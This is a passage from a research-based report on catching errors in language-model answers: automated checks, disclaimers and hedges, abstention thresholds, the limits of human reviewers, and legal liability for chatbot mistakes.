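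Repair succeeded in 80% to 97% of cases, depending on the kind of fact. Detection ranged from 19% to 94%, so it accounted for most of the difference in results. The software caught 82% of wrong molecular formulas, and the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. It caught only 19% of wrong formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%. When the models reviewed their formation energies without the database, they corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong, and the error rate rose to 38%.

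Polat and colleagues added a second detector that flagged an answer if repeated samples disagreed. Detection of wrong formation energies rose to about 94%, but accuracy didn't improve because the model had no way to fix the errors. A flag indicated only that the model seemed unsure, so the model often gave another wrong value. The detector also flagged nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's right answers.

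In a system that revises only flagged answers, the share of wrong answers fixed (c) is the detection rate times the repair rate. The share of right answers spoiled (h) is the false-alarm rate times the share of falsely flagged answers that revision spoils. The bank's check from the start of the report flags 40 of 50 wrong answers and 95 of 950 right ones. Suppose each flag comes with the relevant line of the fee list, and the model repairs 90% of the flagged errors and spoils 5% of the flagged right answers. It fixes 36 answers and spoils about 5, raising accuracy from 95% to 98.1%. If each flag comes with only an instruction to look again, the model might repair 20% and spoil 10%. It would fix 8 answers and spoil 9 or 10, lowering accuracy to slightly below 95%.

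High repair rates also depend on the reference being right, because a model that is given the answer mostly just has to copy it. One of the databases in the chemistry study listed calculated band gaps, while the models gave experimental values. Software that compared the two flagged 116 errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. A correction pass based on those flags would have replaced correct values with less accurate ones.

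### Correcting errors during reasoning

Feedback can also arrive before the answer is finished, so that the model doesn't build on a mistake. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, developed a method for mathematics:

1. As the model writes, a program picks out each completed equation in its working.
2. Algebra software substitutes numbers for the variables and compares the two sides. This takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the model keeps writing in the meantime.
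3. If the sides differ, the program deletes everything after the faulty equation. It adds a note that the line is wrong, usually with the two unequal values, and the model continues from there. The program does this at most three times per problem.

The note doesn't contain the right equation, so the model still has to correct the step. On 2,700 problems, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for a smaller Qwen model. The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text. Answers without a flagged equation were about as accurate as before, as expected, because the program leaves them alone.

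The gains were limited because the program missed some errors and the models did not always fix the ones it caught. Depending on the model, the program found a faulty equation in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it. When it intervened on those problems, the models reached the right answer 21% to 51% of the time. For the larger Qwen model, about 82% of the net improvement came from problems it solved in some attempts but not others. The model gained much less on problems it had never solved, so the method seems better at preventing errors that a model makes only sometimes than errors it makes every time.

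The program checks each equation by itself, without reference to the problem, so it can't detect that the model has misread the question, chosen a method that won't work or calculated correctly from a false premise. It also misses mistakes in prose. It can reject a correct equation that holds only under the problem's assumptions, and the model then receives a false correction.

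## Do warnings make people check?

A general notice that a model can make mistakes rarely changes what people do with its answers. Warnings seem to work better when they concern a particular answer, describe a known weakness or make checking easier. Even then, people who become more cautious often reject correct answers along with wrong ones. A warning can therefore reduce what researchers call overreliance (acting on wrong answers as if they were right) without bringing people closer to appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones.

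### From the warning to a better decision

Suppose the bank's assistant tells a customer that international transfers are free, when they cost 1%. A line under the answer reads "This assistant can make mistakes". The line prevents the error from doing harm only if the customer completes five steps:

1. Notice the line.
2. Doubt this particular answer.
3. Look for the fee somewhere else.
4. Find the right fee and recognise that the answer was wrong.
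5. Act on the right fee.

If 70% of customers complete each step they reach, only 17% complete all five steps. A customer can also skip the check and ignore the answer. That avoids the harm this time, but the same habit would lead the customer to ignore correct answers too.

Most experiments measure only whether people rely on the AI's answer. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the evidence and distinguished between doubt, attempted checks, successful checks and reliance. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. When a warning fails in a study that measures only reliance, it is often unclear whether people overlooked it, dismissed it, or checked and missed the error. The review also found that general warnings, which are among the easiest for a company to add,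 had the weakest and most mixed effects.

### Standing notices

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu tested the best-known standing notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", in a randomised trial with medical students, published in 2026. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, students who saw the notice responded to ChatGPT's diagnostic advice no differently from those who didn't. The review also describes a 2025 experiment by Spearing and others, who warned people that AI is an unreliable source. The warning reduced people's general trust in AI, but particular false claims from an AI influenced them as much as before.

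An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people 18 questions with answers written by GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were true, a third contained subtle errors and a third contained glaring ones. In one example, the correct colour was white, the subtle error was pale violet and the glaring error was neon green. About half of the participants saw a notice with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

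| Type of answer | Average rating without the notice | Average rating with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle error | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Glaring error | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The notice lowered the ratings of false answers and left those of true answers unchanged, as a good warning should. But people can rate an answer lower without acting on it differently. Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer. The notice made them dislike more of the false answers, but it had no significant effect on how many they liked or shared. The fall in ratings, from 3.29 to 3.13, is also small enough to leave most people's decisions unchanged. Even with the notice, participants recognised only 32% of the subtle errors as inaccurate.

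The studies differ in other ways that may matter. Nahar and colleagues asked participants directly how accurate each answer was, which invites doubt, whereas the medical students had to make a diagnosis. The false answers in the Nahar study were also deliberate fabrications, and some were easier to spot than a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would be.

People may have good reason to ignore a standing notice, because it appears with every answer, right or wrong. If the bank's assistant gets 10 of 1,000 answers wrong, a customer who obeys the notice every time makes 100 checks for each error found. With the automatic check described at the start of the report, a customer who checked only the flagged answers would make about 13 checks for each error found.

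A warning inside the answer may work better than one at the edge of the screen. *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, reports a spring 2024 experiment in a Canadian university course on databases, where students used a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, each reply ended with a reminder to verify it. Students answered a difficult question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor, which often gave poor advice. Average scores, out of 1 mark, fell by 0.14 without the reminder and by 0.05 with it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so it may be due to chance.

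The tutor also made students more confident while their scores fell. In their comments, some students asked for citations to course material or a guarantee of accuracy, and one wanted mistakes to count against the tutor rather than the student. These students understood that the tutor was unreliable but didn't want to be responsible for checking it.

### Hedged wording

A model can also express doubt in the answer itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. In two groups, half the answers contained a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could use other sources.

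| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct | Said they did their own internet search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Hedging made no significant difference to how often people using the AI did their own searches, and all three AI groups searched far less than the group without AI.

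The researchers attached the hedges to right and wrong answers at random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges must have worked by making people more careful. In the first-person group, accuracy was about the same on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%), which suggests that people took extra care with every answer.

Extra care helps when half of the answers are wrong, but real systems are usually more accurate than that. When the AI was right, people who saw its unhedged answers got 88.5% of questions right, compared with 77.9% for people without it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers got 33.0% right, compared with 64.7% for people without it. If people behaved the same way with a better system, access to it would raise their overall accuracy if it was right more than about 75% of the time, though they would still do much worse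 on the questions it got wrong.

A hedge would be more useful if it appeared mainly on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and others, in which matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. But a model shows little uncertainty when it makes the same error every time, so hedges based on its uncertainty would be missing from many of those wrong answers. Readers who had learned to look for hedges might then trust those answers more.

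### Less reliance and better reliance

Caution can lower overreliance while also costing people good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects with 400 participants. Each person answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers arranged for a mixture of good and bad advice, and gave it to each participant in one of four forms:

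- **Plain advice.** This group saw a recommended answer with a short explanation.
- **Disclaimer.** The same advice ended with a reminder to verify it.
- **Highlighting.** Words to which the model had given a probability below about 61% appeared in pink, and those below about 37% in stronger red.
- **Implicit answer.** The advice argued for an answer without stating it, so that participants had to work it out.

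The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their own first answer. The last column gives the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often.

| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
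| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting made people 18 percentage points less likely to follow bad advice, but also 14 points less likely to follow good advice, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Whether such a warning helps or harms can therefore depend on how often the model is right. If good and bad advice were equally common, the share of correct decisions would rise only from 55% to 57%. If 95% of the advice were good and people behaved the same way, that share would fall from about 65% to 52.5%.

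The disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), but that result is fragile. It was the only significant improvement in 12 comparisons of the ratio across the two tasks, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. No form of advice improved the ratio on the bean jars.

The other two forms also had drawbacks. Token probabilities reflect doubt about wording as well as facts, so highlighting can draw attention to harmless words. Participants who saw it rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Implicit answers took more effort to use. On the bean jars, the share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%.

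People also judged their own decisions poorly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they decided correctly. A company that asks its customers whether a warning helped could therefore get a misleading answer.

### Sources, explanations and known weaknesses

Links to sources can make an answer easier to check, but an explanation can make checking seem unnecessary. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and others in which explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Explanations also made people rate the answers more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions. Sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanations both reduced reliance on wrong answers.

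However, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that participants in the 2025 experiment clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that the links helped partly by looking credible. The experimenters had chosen accurate, high-quality sources, but many citations in real answers don't support the text beside them. In the hedging experiment, one participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. A reader who does this can think an answer has been checked when the source doesn't support it.

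People read the evidence much more often when it is on the same page. Warren and colleagues had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two supporting documents one click away. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim they saw, and only three people never opened any. Explanations again reduced checking. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one.

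Participants who opened the evidence didn't always spot the error. Participants accepted 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts, but also 35.7% of its wrong ones. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. The participants' only task was to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and a customer with other things to do would probably read less.

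A warning can also describe where a system tends to fail. In 2023, Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people such descriptions for three kinds of task. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. They call this approach promising, though the evidence is still limited.

To write such a warning, a company has to know its model's weaknesses. In the study of loan agreements described earlier, for example, one model was far less accurate when the borrower had slightly exceeded a limit. Unlike a general warning that the model can make mistakes, a notice to recalculate any result close to a limit would direct analysts to the answers most likely to be wrong.

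### Who checks

Whether people check an AI's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. People could check the answers using a button that opened a web search for the question, or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

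Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 opened none, and 54 opened them for only some questions. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking selectively. Some of them may have used other AI tools, which the researchers counted separately, but the gap suggests that people's accounts of their own checking are unreliable.

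People were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to open one if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and much less likely if they trusted chatbots in general. The researchers measured that trust after the task, so the experiment may have influenced it. Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited came from links the chatbot supplied.

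People still relied too much on the AI even though checking was easy, and opening more web pages didn't predict more correct answers. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. But the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more of these tools, so the advantage may have come from differences between people rather than from the extra checking.

Half of the participants got a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warm tone had no significant effect on checking, but it roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. For example, if 40% of people would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, about 58% would accept it from the warm one. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained their decisions. Warmth did not significantly affect the number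 of correct answers, perhaps because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong option.

The sample may not represent ordinary users. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording their browsing.

### Repeated warnings and trust

Habituation, where people stop responding to something they see often, is a plausible problem for a notice that appears with every answer. The researchers who ran the two disclaimer experiments warn that the disclaimers' effect could wear off. But each experiment covered a single task or assignment, so neither can show what happens after months of use.

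Another worry is that a disclaimer makes a system seem honest and so raises trust in it. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that both problems occur, but the evidence is thin. In the study, 52 participants each rated about ten short texts on finance, health or AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, while others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

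People rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.23 for small print, 3.40 for bold text and 3.26 for the banner, and its position had no significant effect. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so the ratings are weak evidence of what the disclaimers did.

Todkar's evidence for habituation is that the texts about AI scored 3.11 with the banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. These scores are practically the same, and the study didn't follow anyone over time. The idea that disclaimers raise trust is based on written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. Some people may well react this way, but the study doesn't show that this is common.

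The larger hedging experiment, by Kim, Liao and colleagues, suggests the opposite. First-person hedges lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but did not significantly change their ratings of its trustworthiness. A few participants suspected that the hedges were there to make the system look thoughtful or to avoid blame. These results concern doubts about particular answers, so people may react differently to a standard disclaimer.

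### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots' answers to health questions once commonly included a warning that an AI is not a doctor, but by early 2025 almost none did. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. To count as a disclaimer, a statement had to say that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice; advice to see a doctor didn't count.

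| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part of the decline could reflect differences between companies. But the rate also fell within OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but were less common on two topics where mistakes are most dangerous, emergencies (4.8%) and the safety of medicines (2.5%).

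Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of responses to medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer with 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, while the other three 2025 models included almost none, so a simple average of the four would be about 10%. Disclaimers still became rarer, but by less than the 1.05% figure suggests.

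The tests ended in April 2025, and companies have since replaced the models, so the figures don't describe the chatbots of late 2026. The researchers also used the developer interface, which returns only the model's text, so their results would not include a standing notice on a chatbot's website.

The study can't show why disclaimers became rarer. For images, more accurate models included fewer of them, but newer models might be more accurate and include fewer disclaimers for unrelated reasons. In O'Donnell's article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn offers the outside opinion that companies may have dropped disclaimers to win users' trust.

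The study also didn't measure whether the missing disclaimers changed what patients did. A statement that an AI is not a doctor is a general warning, the kind that has worked least well in experiments, so its absence may have had little effect on how often people checked. A warning that a particular dose may be wrong, shown beside the official leaflet, would probably help patients more.

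## What does it cost to catch more errors, and who bears the cost?

To catch more errors, a company has to withhold more answers or pay people to review more of them. Customers lose the correct answers that are withheld, and reviewers often spend their time on answers that were already correct. When errors have gotten through, legal responsibility has mostly fallen on whoever used the answer or gave it to a customer, rather than on the company that built the model.

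### The price of a stricter threshold

Researchers describe a threshold's effect with two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk, also called the residual error rate, is the share of those answers that are wrong. For the bank's assistant described at the start of the report, the check lowers coverage from 100% to 86.5% and risk from 5% to 1.2%. Each threshold gives one such pair of numbers, and together the pairs form the risk–coverage curve. A good check withholds mostly wrong answers, so risk falls steeply as coverage drops.

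*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports this tradeoff at several thresholds for small open models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 37.5% of its answers wrong when it answered the 80% of questions it seemed surest of, and 25.7% wrong when it answered only 50%. For every 100 questions, moving from 80% to 50% removed about 17 wrong answers and 13 right ones, and left about 13 wrong answers.

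The quality of the score matters even more if a company can tolerate few errors. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the same model could answer only 0.9% of questions at a 10% error rate among the answers shown when the average token probability decided which answers to show, but 46.3% when the model judged its own answers.

A system's error rate means little without its coverage, the share of questions it answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers fewer than 5% correctly. The second might be just as accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident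 about.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many withheld answers were wrong, across three open models and three sets of factual questions. Of the answers withheld using token probability, 59% were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy. The remaining 41% and 15% were correct answers that users would not have seen. These models made many errors, which raises both the 59% and the 85%.

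Developers can also train a model to decline questions it would get wrong. One such method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The original model had got about 84% of the questions that the trained model declined wrong, which is no better than the result for semantic entropy. The trained model had a lower risk at the same coverage, but mainly because training had also improved its answers. A company can't easily adjust the model's caution after training, and such models tend to settle into a narrow, conservative range of coverage. Zhang and colleagues recommend training for accuracy alone and using a separate check to decide when to decline. At the same coverage, this lowered risk by an average of 1.5 percentage points compared with TruthRL, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

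### When to send an answer to a person

If a check can only pass or fail an answer, its verdict is a guess when evidence is missing. Many systems would do better with a third verdict, "unresolved", for cases such as a cited page that won't load or two judges that disagree. In the large citation study described earlier, the researchers couldn't retrieve 36.8% of the cited pages. Passing those citations would approve claims never checked against a source, and failing them would reject many claims that were probably fine. An unresolved answer can go to a slower check or to a person.

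Whether a person should look at an answer depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss if a wrong answer reaches the customer, r the cost of a review and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. Showing the answer unreviewed costs qL on average. Reviewing it costs r, plus (1 − d)qL for the errors the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when r + (1 − d)qL is less than qL, which means

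q > r / (dL)

If a review costs $4, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and an error costs $200, the bank should review any answer with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The answers that pass its automatic check are wrong 1.2% of the time, so reviewing all of them would cost more than it saved. The answers it flags are wrong 30% of the time, so they are well worth reviewing.

The bank could also withhold the answer and send the customer to a telephone line. If that costs $20, withholding becomes cheaper than review once q exceeds 40%. The bank would then show answers with q below 2.5%, review those between 2.5% and 40%, and withhold the rest. Yang and colleagues trace this reasoning to Chow (1970), who worked out how to balance the cost of errors against the cost of rejecting cases.

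The rule works only if the system can estimate q for each answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Systems with similar benchmark scores can therefore need different numbers of reviewers.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

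*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, ICML 2026) examines when a system should follow a cheap, unreliable check with an expensive, reliable one. The cheap check scores each answer from 0 to 1. The paper proves that if these scores are calibrated, at least one optimal policy uses two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and runs the expensive check on the rest.

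To be useful, the weak check needs to be calibrated and to give many scores near 0 or 1, which Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. If 95% of answers are right, a check that scores every answer 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The more scores fall in the middle, the more often the system has to use the stronger check.

Their method adjusts both thresholds as answers arrive to keep two error rates near chosen targets: the share of wrong answers that the system accepts unchecked, and the share of right answers that it rejects unchecked. They tested it on small Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposed one digit at a time and a single mistake could ruin the puzzle.

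| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Expensive check at every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The first two resource-intensive checks per puzzle brought most of the benefit. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the lightweight scores were less decisive, there was less room to cut these checks. The system solved 60% of problems with 2 resource-intensive checks each, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

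The guarantee covers only the average over all answers, so the error rate can be much higher on one type of question. If the company has a fixed budget, each question it passes to a more expensive model also leaves less money for later questions. *Belief-Guided Inference Control for Large Language Model Services via Verifiable Observations* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that accounts for this when deciding whether to pass a question on.

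Kiyani and colleagues also define the expensive check's verdict as correct. Human inspection is one of their examples, but people who review AI output miss a large share of its errors.

### What human reviewers miss

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge first made this argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and operators who no longer do the task lose the skill they need in an emergency. The machine also handles the routine cases, which leaves the person with the hardest ones.

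An experiment with doctors fits this argument. Biro and others (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy. If the bank's reviewers caught only a third of errors instead of 80%, the error rate at which review pays for itself would rise from 2.5% to 6%.

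Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half of them received advice containing deliberate errors and scored significantly lower than the rest. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, puts their score at 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm done by wrong advice but not whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

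Reviewers can also notice an error and fail to act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong output, hardly more than the 17% they revised after a correct one. In an experiment cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while they missed defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a particular fault.

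### How the evidence affects reviewers

Changing what reviewers see can double the share of errors they catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The catch rates and the last two columns below are calculated from the published averages.

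| Evidence | Time per answer | Errors caught | Correct answers accepted | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 91% | About 207 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 84% | About 136 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 40% | 98% | About 209 seconds |

The explanations nearly halved the time reviewers spent on each answer, but reviewers caught so few errors that they spent as much time per error caught as they did with the full article. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Reviewers might miss fewer errors with a more neutral explanation.

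The three groups' overall accuracy, between 81% and 86%, didn't differ significantly. A company that measured only overall accuracy could conclude that the explanations saved time without reducing accuracy. This measure would be even more misleading if fewer answers were wrong. If 5% were wrong and people behaved the same way, the group with explanations would have the highest overall accuracy, about 95%, while still missing most of the errors.

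### Rare errors and false alarms

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority judgement of seven students raised the miss rate further, because a majority vote amplifies errors that most people make. The task involved images and no AI suggestions, so the exact figures may not apply to reviewers of text.

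False alarms probably cause the same problem, because they make real errors rare in the queue. Once the bank's generator improves, only 7% of flagged answers contain errors, and an employee who has just approved a dozen good answers will expect the next one to be good too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of verifying very accurate output can therefore rise as the model improves. Higher volume can also outweigh better accuracy. If AI tools triple the number of applications to a government agency while better screening halves the error rate, the agency makes 50% more harmful approvals.

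Reviewers who are paid for accuracy also have less reason to look for errors as errors get rarer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final outputs, the pay needed to keep a self-interested reviewer working grows without limit as the AI improves. In a simple version of the model, a reviewer whose effort is e catches a share e of the errors, at a personal cost of e²/2. Effort matters only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability q, so if each correct output earns a bonus B, effort raises the expected bonus by qeB. The reviewer does best by choosing e = qB. To have half of the errors caught, the company must offer a bonus of 10 units when 5% of outputs are wrong, but 50 units when 1% are.

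They propose planting errors whose correct answers the company already knows, and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them. If 5% of the outputs contain a planted error and each catch earns 10 units, the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.5, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. The bonus averages only a quarter of a unit per output. Planted errors also let the company measure d directly. But reviewers must not be able to recognise them, and real reviewers care about more than money.

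Epping and colleagues found a related benefit in an experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. People missed fewer of these cancerous cells when half of the practice images mixed into their work were cancerous than when 20% were, but they also raised more false alarms. Statistical correction also reduced misses. With 20% cancerous practice images, majority votes missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. The combined judgements missed about 9% when people instead gave probabilities, which the researchers corrected for each person's and the group's habits.

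### When review works

Human review can remove most errors under the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those drafts, so reviewers had good reason to expect them. A clinician who was in the room also knows what the patient said without having to reconstruct it from the draft.

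Whether a reviewer catches an error also depends on the reviewer's experience and the kind of error. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI drafts and found one that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. *For the record* points out that omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing.

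Reviewers also need checking to be easy and the consequences of an error to be obvious. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people engaged more with an AI's output when either was true. It argues that shallow review is rational when approval takes one click, a proper check takes far longer and the harm seems remote. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One admitted, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Some noticed only later that they had checked too little.

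Checking draft notes takes clinicians time. In one simulation that *For the record* cites, they took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-written notes unedited, and that the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. An unedited note may have been correct, so the 14.9% doesn't show how often physicians skipped the review.

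A Dartmouth study of patient messages concluded that AI-drafted replies often create more editing work than they save, as Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (2026). The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations, using a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

### Who is responsible

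A company may be liable for its chatbot's mistakes even if the customer could have checked the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could claim the discount after buying a ticket, and linked to a page that said otherwise. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions don't bind other courts, ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

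Lawyers have no such protection, because checking citations is part of their job. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early case from 2023, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that a language model had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since compiled a public database of similar cases. It listed 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,545 on 4 June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* gives 1,600.

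Not all of these cases ended in a penalty. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and some of the growth in cases may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully.

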